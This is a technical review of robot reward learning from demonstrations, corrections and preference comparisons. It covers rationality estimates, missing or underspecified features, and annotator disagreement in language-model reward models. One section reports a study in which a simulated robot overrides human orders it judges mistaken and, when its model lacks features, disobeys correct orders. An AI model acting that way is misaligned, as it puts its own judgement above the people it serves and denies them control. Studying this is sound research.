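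How the robot should respond to a low β depends on the task. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests that the robot ask for clarification when a misunderstanding would be serious, and ignore the input when it already knows its task and is only accommodating preferences. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), a robot that helps a person steer hands back control when none of the intentions it knows can explain the person's input. In a case study and a user study, this method outperformed earlier methods on unfamiliar tasks and still performed well on familiar ones.

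### Tests with demonstrations

For the 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm by hand. The arm held a cup of coffee, and each person moved it from a cupboard shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table, and distance from the laptop. The researchers analysed the demonstrations afterwards, using 19 combinations of weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 sample paths to represent all the paths the person could have taken.

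They expected β to be high when the instruction concerned a feature in the model and low otherwise. Two of the four scenarios matched this expectation, and two were designed to be harder.

| Instruction | In the robot's model? | Result from single demonstrations | Result from all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct goal and high β for 10 of the 12 | Correct goal, moderately high β |
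| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for every goal | Even more probability on the lowest β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for "avoid the laptop" in some, low β in others | Low β, with "avoid the laptop" slightly ahead |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal | Correct goal, reasonably high β |

The laptop scenario shows that β also falls when people make ordinary mistakes. A single good demonstration gave a β of about 100, but all 12 demonstrations together gave about 1, because two people had moved the cup too close to the laptop.

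In the table scenario, the robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal path under its formula dropped straight to the tabletop and stayed just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations scored poorly even though the robot had the right feature. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

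Changing the starting position produced the more dangerous failure. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it well away from the laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that it should avoid the laptop. A low β would have made it cautious, but here β was high and the goal was wrong. This scenario contradicts the claim in Bobu's summary that poorly explained demonstrations always led to a low β.

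The 2020 paper reports how many people's demonstrations the method classified correctly only for the laptop scenario, where it was 10 out of 12. The paper shows that a low β can reveal a missing feature, but it does not report how often the method misses one or raises a false alarm.

### A faster estimate for physical corrections

The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond to a push while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues split it into two parts by assuming that the person first decides which feature values they want and then chooses the easiest push that produces them. After a push, the robot does the following:

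1. It works out how the push would bend its planned path, and what the feature values would be on the new path.
2. It searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values.
3. It estimates β by comparing the effort of the two pushes.
4. It uses this estimate to calculate the probability, p, that the features in its model explain the push.
5. It adjusts its weights in proportion to p and plans a new path.

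To derive the estimate in step 3, let E be the squared size of the actual push and E* that of the smallest one, let k be the number of joints, and let λ be the weight that the person puts on effort. After an approximation to the sum over all possible pushes, the probability of the actual push is proportional to

β^(k/2) · exp(−β · λ · (E − E*))

The first factor grows with β and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the value of β that makes the push most likely:

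β = k / (2λ · (E − E*))

With seven joints and λ set to 1, a person who wants the cup lower and pushes almost straight down might produce an E of 10 and an E* of 9.5, so β is 7. If a person who wants more room pushes mostly sideways, E might again be 10, but a downward push with an E of 3 would have lowered the cup just as much, so E* is 3 and β is only 0.5.

This estimate measures only how efficiently the push changed the features in the model, not how well a goal explains the push. Suppose the person pushes the arm straight down to keep it away from a hanging lamp that is not in the model. The push is an efficient way to lower the cup, so β is high and the robot wrongly learns that the person wants the cup lower.

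Step 4 requires earlier pushes for which the researchers know whether the relevant feature was in the model. They fit one distribution to the β values of the explained pushes and another to those of the unexplained ones, then use Bayes' rule to calculate p for a new push. Since people often change several features by accident, the robot makes a separate estimate for each feature.

The update in step 5 is

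new weights = old weights − α · p · (feature values after the push − planned feature values)

where α sets the speed of learning. Ordinary methods are the special case in which p is always 1. If p is 0.1, the push changes the weights by about a tenth as much, and if p is 0, the arm goes back to its original path when the person lets go. The whole process is close to real time. Replanning is the slowest part, and the robot ignores further pushes until it has finished.

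### Tests with corrections

To test the estimate of β, Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people to push the arm once while it carried a cup along a fixed path. They asked each person to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The robot did not learn during this experiment. They then calculated what β would have been if the robot had known different subsets of the features, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained depending on the subset.

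β was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For unexplained pushes it was close to zero, while for explained ones it varied widely because some people made clumsier corrections than others. The unexplained pushes still changed the features in the model, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false. A difference in averages does not show how often the robot would misjudge a single push, though, and some clumsy pushes about a known feature would probably look unexplained.

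In the user study, the robot learned while it worked. Another 12 people, aged 18 to 30 and mostly with technical backgrounds, each did four tasks with two versions of the robot. One version assumed its hypotheses fully explained every push, and the other estimated β. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each problem, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the faulty and correct paths before they started, so they all taught the same goal.

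When the model lacked the feature, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the correct feature values (p = 0.001), and its weights shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the model had the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly on either measure (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.1584). With only 12 participants, the study doesn't rule out a small loss from the extra caution.

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but their ratings of how well it understood or completed the task did not differ significantly. The statistics for unintended learning are inconsistent, since F(1,7) = 9.15 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, not the stated 0.0046. Both values are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

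The 2018 and 2020 papers give identical statistics for both experiments with corrections, so they provide only one set of evidence. That evidence supports only the claim that estimating β stops a push about a missing feature from spoiling what the robot has already learned. The robot still does not learn what the person wanted. The robot also had the advantage of calibration data from the same kind of arm and the same kinds of correction, and Bobu and colleagues have no automatic way to repeat that calibration for a new task.

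### Disobedience caused by a missing feature

A robot that lacks a feature may also overrule correct orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who knows the true weights and gives a robot an order at each step, but sometimes gives a poor one. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that looks best, even if it differs from the order.

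If the robot's model is correct and it acts on its average belief about the weights, it does at least as well, in expectation, as a robot that always obeys. It can combine evidence from many orders to recognise some of the poor ones. This guarantee no longer holds if the model is missing features. An order that depends on a missing feature can look like a mistake, so the robot obeys less often than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys.

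Irrelevant extra features did much less harm in the simulations than missing ones. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. This advice conflicts with the need to keep the state space small enough for planning.

They also propose a way for the robot to notice the problem. Their robot uses the weights that make the orders so far most likely. Given only one order, it chooses weights that make that order the best action, if any such weights exist. It should therefore agree with almost every order when it considers that order on its own. For the first ten rounds, the robot obeys every order and checks how often it agrees in this way. If the rate is well below 100%, it concludes that its model is probably wrong and keeps obeying.

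In the simulations, this check improved the robot's performance when features were missing and made no difference when it had all of them. The check also does not require an accurate β, because a wrong value rescales the estimated weights without changing the robot's choices.

The check becomes weaker as the robot's model includes more features. Suppose there are ten possible actions, as in the simulations. If the model has only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can ever be best, so an order for any of the other eight is a warning. With nine or more features that vary independently, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights. The robot can then explain any single order, so the check will never detect a missing feature, however important.

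The two methods also differ in how the robot responds to input it cannot explain. The robot in the simulations carries out the order without trusting its interpretation of it, whereas the arm in the user study mostly disregards the push and returns to a path the person just objected to.

### When some goal always fits

Bobu and colleagues describe the same problem as perhaps the biggest limitation of their own method. A robot with a rich hypothesis space can nearly always find some goal that explains a single input fairly well, so it may mistake a missing feature for slight noise. A richer hypothesis space makes a missing feature less likely but harder to detect.

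They reply that the robot needs more input, and more varied input, because a wrong goal is unlikely to explain all of it. As a rough calculation, suppose the robot considers 20 wrong goals, and each has a 50% chance of fitting any one input by coincidence. At least one of them will almost certainly fit the first input. After ten inputs from unrelated situations, the chance that at least one has fitted all ten is below 2%. Even with a million wrong goals, 26 inputs would bring that chance below 2%.

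However, the calculation depends on the situations being unrelated. If the laptop is always on the same side of the table as the person, a goal that explains the first demonstration will also explain the hundredth. In the scenario with the changed starting position, the robot's confidence stayed low only because some people happened to take a path without regard to the laptop.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give a more direct example. They put a harmless cup next to a laptop that a robot had to avoid, and trained several models on movements of the robot's arm away from the laptop. None of the models learned that only the laptop mattered. When they instead kept the robot's movement fixed and moved the laptop, one model learned a cost function close to the correct one. The researchers generated the training examples themselves,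 so we don't yet know whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop.

Words can also reveal a missing feature that is not apparent from the robot's movements. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person makes a spoken or written correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model then checks whether the robot's current features cover the correction and proposes a new feature if they do not. This method does not depend on β, so it could work even when a wrong goal fits the person's movements perfectly. However, the person must mention the right thing, and the language model must correctly assess whether the current features cover it.

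Other recent work keeps β but uses it for a different purpose. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β to show which features the person's demonstrations covered well. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on this kind of diagnosis. It assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so it addresses poor teaching rather than a feature missing from the list.

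## The view that the person's teaching left a known feature unclear

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu argue that a robot can have every feature it needs and still misjudge what a person wants, because the person taught one of the features badly. In their example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person wants the cup to stay clear of a laptop, but concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. As a result, the cup passes the laptop at a different distance in each demonstration. The robot measures that distance, but most methods treat a feature that varies between demonstrations as one the person doesn't care about. The robot therefore later carries the coffee too close to the laptop.

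A feature can also end up underspecified without divided attention. Some features are physically hard to control, and some training set-ups give the person no chance to show how to handle a feature, for instance because an obstacle is always at the edge of the workspace.

### A separate rationality value for each feature

The usual Boltzmann model has a single β for everything the person does. It cannot describe someone who holds the cup upright every time but forgets about the laptop, since a high β predicts care with both and a low β predicts care with neither. The researchers therefore give each feature its own value. The probability of a path τ is then proportional to

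exp(β₁ · θ₁ · φ₁(τ) + … + βₖ · θₖ · φₖ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the total value of feature i along the path, θᵢ is the weight the person gives that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect it.

Each β appears only multiplied by its weight, so demonstrations can reveal only the product. Suppose one person gives the laptop a weight of 2 but has a β of 0.1 for it, and another gives it a weight of 0.2 and has a β of 1. The first cares a lot but pays little attention, and the second cares little but pays full attention. The product is 0.2 for both, so the model predicts the same paths from them. If the product is zero, the person may be completely indifferent or completely inattentive. The difference matters because the robot should act on the person's weights without copying their lapses in attention. If the two people in the example dislike detours equally, the one with a weight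 of 2 would accept a detour ten times as long for the same extra distance from the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues use a single β and require the squared weights to add up to 1. That requirement is not enough here because four features give eight unknowns, while the demonstrations supply at most four products and the requirement adds only one equation.

The reverse problem is to infer attention when the reward is known. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to overlook ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Because the researchers knew what the drivers wanted, they could estimate these tendencies from 125 drives each. The estimates were better for cones than for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually attended to parked cars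 anyway, which hid their tendency to overlook them. In the coffee cup example, both the person's weights and their attention are unknown, so the robot needs information from outside the demonstrations.

### How the robot finds underspecified features

The method, *Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying* (ASQ), relies on the idea that people keep a feature within a narrow range when they attend to it and let it drift when they don't. It works as follows:

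1. A language model goes through a list of candidate features and keeps those that matter for the task.
2. The robot calculates the variance of each remaining feature across the demonstrations.
3. It compares each variance with what it would expect if the person had attended to the feature, and if they had not.
4. It calculates how probable it is that each subset of the features is the underspecified one, and picks the most probable subset.
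5. It names those features to the person and asks for more demonstrations.
6. It learns the weights from the old and new demonstrations together.

Step 3 is necessary because a variance that is large for one feature may be normal for another. To get the expected variances, the researchers simulate a person for every subset of the features, with a β of 80 for the features in the subset and 0 for the rest, and generate 20 demonstrations from each simulated person. They then draw ten of these at random, record the variance of each feature, and repeat this 500 times. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for when the person attends to it and one for when they don't, and the researchers fit a chi-squared curve to each.

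For step 4, let U be a possible set of underspecified features and vᵢ the variance of feature i. Then

P(U | v₁, …, vₖ) ∝ P(U) · P(v₁ | U) · … · P(vₖ | U)

Each factor comes from the "unattended" curve if the feature is in U and from the "attended" curve otherwise. The language model supplies the prior, P(U), by ruling out features.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the features are scaled so that their variance averages 1 when the person attends to them and 4 when they don't. For ten demonstrations, chi-squared curves with nine degrees of freedom make a variance of v more likely under inattention than under attention by a factor of exp(3.375 · v) / 512. If the robot starts with even odds for each feature, it gets:

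| Feature | Invented variance | Factor in favour of inattention | Probability of inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup angle | 0.8 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Height above the table | 1.2 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Distance from the person | 2.0 | 1.7 | 63% |
| Distance from the laptop | 3.0 | 49 | 98% |

The most probable of the 16 possible subsets, at 54%, contains the distance from the person and the distance from the laptop. The subset with only the distance from the laptop has a probability of 32%. The robot asks about both distances, even though its evidence that the person neglected the distance from themselves is fairly weak.

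In this example, the robot could have flagged every feature with a variance above 1.85 without considering subsets. This works whenever the prior and the variances treat the features as independent, as they do here. The researchers keep the list short partly because the number of subsets grows rapidly, but that growth matters only if the model links features together. They acknowledge that real features are often correlated. If the laptop is next to the person, for example, someone who is only trying to keep the cup away from people will also keep it at a steady distance from the laptop, and the variance for the laptop will look like the result of careful teaching.

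A feature that never had a chance to vary causes a similar error. If the laptop is always in a far corner, its distance from the cup may hardly change between demonstrations, and the robot may conclude that the person was controlling that distance. The researchers give an obstacle at the edge of the workspace as one example of underspecification, but their test could miss this case.

### Learning from the new demonstrations

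For instance, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. If the person was inattentive before, the new demonstrations should show what they want. If they don't care about the distance, it should keep varying.

The robot then has two sets of demonstrations in which the person attended to different features. For the original set, it assigns a low β to the flagged features and a high β to the others, and for the new set it does the reverse. The varying laptop distances in the first set therefore have little effect on what the robot learns, as does any carelessness about the cup's angle in the second. The researchers chose the high and low values by testing them on simulated people.

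The result therefore depends heavily on the diagnosis. If the robot fails to flag the laptop, it assigns a high β to the original laptop distances and interprets their variation as indifference. If it flags a feature that the person taught well, it discards good evidence.

### Tests in simulation

The main simulation used an arm with seven joints and the four features in the invented example. Each simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the features, followed by up to five that attended only to whatever the robot asked about. To score a learned reward, the researchers used it to pick the 20 best paths from a test set, averaged the true reward of those paths, and normalised the result by the range of true rewards in the set. They ran everything with five random seeds and compared ASQ with four alternatives:

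- "Oracle" knew which features were underspecified.
- "Random-Demo" asked about randomly chosen features, with a new choice for each demonstration.
- "Random-Feat" chose features at random once and kept asking about them.
- "ASQ-Unweighted" asked the same questions as ASQ but gave all the demonstrations the same β values.

With one underspecified feature, ASQ beat both random methods in all four cases. The gain was clearest for the cup's angle and the distances from the person and the laptop. When the underspecified feature was height above the table, the reward started high because paths that were good on the other three features could also happen to be low. ASQ also beat both random methods for all six pairs of underspecified features, though by varying amounts.

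The researchers then added the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which the simulated person didn't care about. They used GPT-5.2 to remove irrelevant features before the variance test. ASQ matched or beat the random methods in every case. In a simpler test on a five-by-five grid with two features, ASQ performed as well as Oracle.

Random questions are an easy baseline to beat. With four features, a random question has a one-in-four chance of being useful, so five extra demonstrations include only 1.25 useful ones on average. The comparison with Oracle is more informative, and ASQ came close to it in the main simulation too. However, the researchers report reward curves but no detection accuracy, so it is unclear how often the variance test picked the right features. In their later work on preference queries, Merker and colleagues found that the test sometimes flagged well-taught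 features, which lowered the reward before the first query.

The simulated people, like those used to build the reference distributions, also attended to each feature either reliably or not at all. Real people may pay partial attention or lose concentration halfway through a path, so their variances could fall between the two curves.

### The user study

Twelve people, with an average age of 28.5 and moderate experience with robots, taught a real Franka arm by guiding it with their hands. Each tried three kinds of request. In the "unguided" condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the "rollout" condition, it first showed how it would do the task. In the "explanation" condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Each condition had two tasks, one with distance from the person underspecified and one with distance from the laptop underspecified. Participants gave three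 demonstrations per task, for a total of 216.

All participants knew from the start that the cup should stay upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. The explanation always named the correct feature. The study therefore tested whether naming a feature helps people teach it, not whether the robot can identify that feature itself or recognise when a person really is indifferent to a feature.

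| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in normalised reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Tasks in which people reported emphasising the underspecified feature | 20 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Average workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The change in reward was significantly better in the explanation condition than in the other two (p < 0.001 for both), while workload and preferences did not differ significantly. The improvement was small, about 2% of the range of true rewards. In the other two conditions, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse. Watching the robot also seems to have misled some people, since *Robots That Know What to Ask* reports that they often misidentified the feature the robot had failed to learn.

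Most of the improvement came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the separate β values, the explanation condition changed by −0.017 instead of +0.021. When the researchers applied the separate values in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly (p ≥ 0.183). They point out that assuming people focused on a feature is justified only if the robot asked them to. That is a fair defence of the explanation, but the weighting also requires the robot to know which feature was underspecified, and here the researchers gave it that information. A robot that had to rely on its own variance test might gain less.

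The demonstrations partly support the idea that features vary more when people stop attending to them. When the robot named one feature, participants differed more on the others. In the task about distance from the person, for example, the standard deviation of their average distances from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as in the unguided condition.

But participants also differed more from one another on the feature the robot had named. In the laptop task, the standard deviation of their average distances from the laptop was 0.137 with an explanation, 0.109 after a rollout and 0.062 without guidance. The researchers suggest that some people tried to show a safe working distance while others moved the cup as far away as possible. These figures measure differences between people, whereas ASQ measures variation within one person's demonstrations, so they don't refute the method. But they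 suggest that a robot that pools demonstrations from several careful people could wrongly infer that none of them were paying attention.

### Errors in the list of features

The variance test cannot distinguish a feature the person forgot from one that doesn't matter, so the language model has to make that distinction first. If the distance to a fork had a variance of 4, for example, the factor in favour of inattention would be more than 1,000, and without the language model the robot would ask about the fork.

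If the language model wrongly rules out the laptop, the robot never tests its variance and so never gets the 98% in the invented example. The robot also doesn't ask about the laptop, so nothing prompts the person to correct the mistake. The learned reward then either leaves the laptop out or treats its varying distance as a sign of indifference. Either way, the result is the same as it would have been without ASQ. Wrongly keeping the fork is a less serious error, because the robot then wastes some of the person's time on it.

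The researchers' prompt makes the more serious error more likely. It instructs the model to keep a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to reject it if this is unclear. It also asks what a typical person would consider necessary, so the model could reject a feature that matters only to this user, such as the distance to an inherited bowl. The later work queries the model ten times and takes a majority vote, which reduces random errors but not a consistent bias.

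*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same weakness in a related method, where a language model marks the parts of the robot's state that matter for an instruction. Deleting the unmarked parts loses useful information whenever the model is wrong. The method in the paper instead trains the robot with a penalty for letting those parts affect the reward, so strong evidence from the demonstrations can still outweigh the model's judgement. This would do little for the laptop, because an inattentive person's demonstrations contain hardly any evidence about it.

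The method cannot find a feature that was never on the candidate list, and the omission can lead the robot to ask about the wrong one. If the person sometimes lowers the cup to avoid a hanging lamp that is not on the list, the cup's height will vary, and the robot may ask about height.

Something similar can happen when the importance of a feature depends on the situation. Suppose the person keeps full cups away from the laptop but doesn't mind where empty ones go. If the robot does not record how full the cup is, the distance between cup and laptop will vary even though the person was attentive throughout. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) handles such preferences by showing people two situations and asking which better respects a particular feature. This works only if the robot's description of the situations includes how full the cup is.

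### Spread in behaviour and unpredictability in feedback

The search by Basich and colleagues looks for unpredictable variation in the person's responses in one state, while ASQ measures how much one feature's value varies across the paths the person demonstrates. When this spread is large, it points to a particular feature, whereas an indiscriminate state shows that something is wrong in that state but not which feature is responsible. However, the robot can only measure the spread of features it has, while a feature it has never recorded can still make feedback unpredictable.

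Either signal can occur without the other. The person with the coffee cup might approve every path that keeps the cup upright, no matter how far the cup is from the laptop. Their approvals would be predictable, and only the spread of the distances would suggest a problem.

For the reverse case, suppose the campus robot already records door size, but its supervisor notices the size only half the time. The supervisor approves every light door and refuses a heavy door only when they notice its size, so half of the responses at heavy doors are approvals. The method of Basich and colleagues would flag the state and search for another feature, but none of the robot's sensors records whether the supervisor was paying attention. Asking the supervisor to consider the door's size would fix this. ASQ in its current form would not detect the problem, because it works with demonstrations, not approvals.

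Inattention can also make comparisons look inconsistent. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) describes people who compare two options using only the features that stand out for that pair. Such a person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though they would rank all three consistently if they considered every feature. Adding features would not help a robot that already has them all, but the robot would need information about which ones the person considered in each comparison.

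## The view that the variation is noise or disagreement between people

An agent's designer can also accept that some feedback is unpredictable and give the agent an error rate for people's feedback instead of another feature. People make mistakes, even about features they care about. An error rate is a single number, which the campus robot could estimate from 60 requests with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Adding five yes-or-no features would divide those 60 requests among 32 kinds of closed door, an average of fewer than two each.

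A search for missing features can also find some that don't exist. Suppose the supervisor answers at random, and the robot tests 50 irrelevant features, each with a 5% chance of seeming to matter. If the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will seem to matter. Validation would catch most of these false discoveries, but only if the robot has enough records.

Some noise also does no lasting harm. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, an agent that learns from comparisons still ranks the options correctly by their average value if the errors are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. An annotator who misjudges every chatbot response by a random amount will sometimes pick the worse of two responses, but will pick the better one more than half the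 time. The proof doesn't apply if the variation depends on the response, for example if people agree about plain answers but not about jokes.

### How the Bradley–Terry model builds in noise

Developers of language models usually turn people's choices into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

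As *RewardUQ* (2026) explains, this model assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that all the randomness is in the label. If 60% of the labels favour response A, the model fits a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and treats A as slightly better for everyone. It would fit the same difference if 60% of the annotators always chose A and the other 40% always chose B. In that case, every label could be predicted from the annotator's identity, but the model doesn't take that as an input.

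Developers often remove the disagreement before training. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority voting as standard practice. If three of five annotators choose A, the training data contain the same label as if all five had.

A more flexible approach lets the amount of noise vary between people. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the annotator's context. A positive factor means the annotator tends to choose the response with the higher true reward, and a factor of zero or less indicates "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". But all annotators still share one true reward, so the model has no good way to describe a competent annotator who prefers shorter answers.

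### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. It includes missing features of the situation, such as the day of the week if people's preferences depend on it. It also includes who is answering and which instructions they received. Random errors count too, because they affect the answer and the data don't include them.

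Their main example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's feedback therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

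They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison against the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any reward. The model fits best when each response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A response with more wins must therefore get a higher reward, whichever responses it beat.

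The following numbers are invented. Suppose 60% of the students come from high-income families, and every student always picks the topic they value more.

| Topic | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| Pell Grant | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 70% |
| Campus jobs | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 20% |

If the company compares only essay tips and the Pell Grant, essay tips win 60% of the time and get the higher reward, even though the grant has more than twice the average value. If the company adds campus jobs, the grant still wins only 40% of its comparisons with essay tips, but it wins all of its comparisons with campus jobs. This raises its Borda count to 70% and moves it into first place, although no student has changed their mind. The fitted model also predicts that 58% of students prefer the grant to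 essay tips, when only 40% do.

The high-income students also have a reason to lie. If they claimed to prefer campus jobs to the grant, the grant's Borda count would fall to 40% and essay tips would be first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is well known for creating this incentive.

Comparisons also don't measure how strongly these students feel. If low-income students valued the grant at 2 and campus jobs at 1, every comparison would have the same result, but essay tips would now have the highest average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. They don't claim that the average is always the right target, since it can give a lot of weight to a small group with extreme preferences.

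Recording each student's family income would make every choice in this example predictable. Income is therefore a missing feature, as door size is for the campus robot, except that it describes the person giving the feedback.

### Estimating the share of variance due to hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of possible values instead of a single number. They call this *distributional preference learning*. In one version, the distribution is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model predicts

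P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In the other version, which they call categorical, the model spreads the probability over a fixed set of evenly spaced values. A response gets a wide distribution if it often loses to poor responses but also often beats excellent ones.

The model then estimates how much of the variation in value the responses themselves explain:

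r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response's distribution)

If the variance of the responses' means is 3 and the average variance within each response's distribution is 1, r² is 0.75. Hidden context accounts for the other 25% of the variance.

The first test of the method used an artificial problem in which each option was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The ordinary model followed the Borda count, which ranks the options above 0.8 in the middle even though they have the highest average value. The distributional models correctly gave those options a large variance.

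A test with real data used HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses. For half the choices, annotators picked the more helpful response, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The models had no information about which question the annotators had answered.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
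| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the effect of combining the two sets. The absolute level of r² is harder to interpret, because one version gives 0.53 for a single objective and the other gives 0.53 for the combined data. A low r² also doesn't show what the hidden context is, because random errors lower r² too.

Another difficulty is that language-model datasets often contain only two responses to each prompt. If one response wins 84% of the time, their means could differ by 1 with a combined spread of 1, or by 2 with a combined spread of 2. Data from similar prompts has to determine which is right.

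Hidden context in this dataset affected how reward models judged harmful responses. The researchers collected prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, with a safe and a harmful response to each. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness. The categorical model preferred it 32.1% of the time, but this fell to 13.4% when the researchers ranked responses by the low end of their score distributions.

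Those results are from 2023, and later tests exposed weaknesses in the normal version. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it correctly predicted annotators' choices only 53% of the time on one dataset and 57% on another, compared with 65% and 68% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same labels. They raised its accuracy to 66% and 68% by also using ties and the strength of each preference, and by allowing for similar responses to get similar scores. The original training method therefore caused most of the shortfall. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extended the normal version with two anchors, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained language models that rate text to predict the full distribution of human judgements.

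### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues also studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets of responses to open-ended requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers left out pairs for which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

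The researchers read 100 disagreements from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes. Three of them then classified another 50 from each. These were some of the most common causes, and a single disagreement could have several:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| More than one valid reading of the request | 20% | 22% |
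| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers chatbot errors, which annotators may overlook or take more or less seriously. Disagreements about refusals were also common in MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and that treating them as simple noise is a mistake.

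Their evidence shows that most disagreements have a plausible reason, but not that this reason caused them. If a tired annotator chooses at random between a long and a short response, the result can look like a disagreement about length. Each annotator judged a pair only once, so the data don't show whether they would have given the same answer again. The three researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes (Cohen's κ was 0.59 and 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

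If the reasons given for the variation are right, most are not features that the reward model lacks. The model can detect how long a response is and whether it uses headings, but it has no information about whether this particular person likes long answers or which reading of an ambiguous request they had in mind.

In principle, a Bradley–Terry model trained on every annotator's vote could reflect an even split by giving both responses nearly the same reward, but it still could not distinguish a pair that divides people from a pair whose responses everyone finds equally good. Zhang and colleagues found that in practice reward models didn't reflect the split at all. They tested whether a small difference in reward could identify the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, measured by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

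| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Improved normal version | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Model that predicts the distribution of ratings | – | 0.648 |

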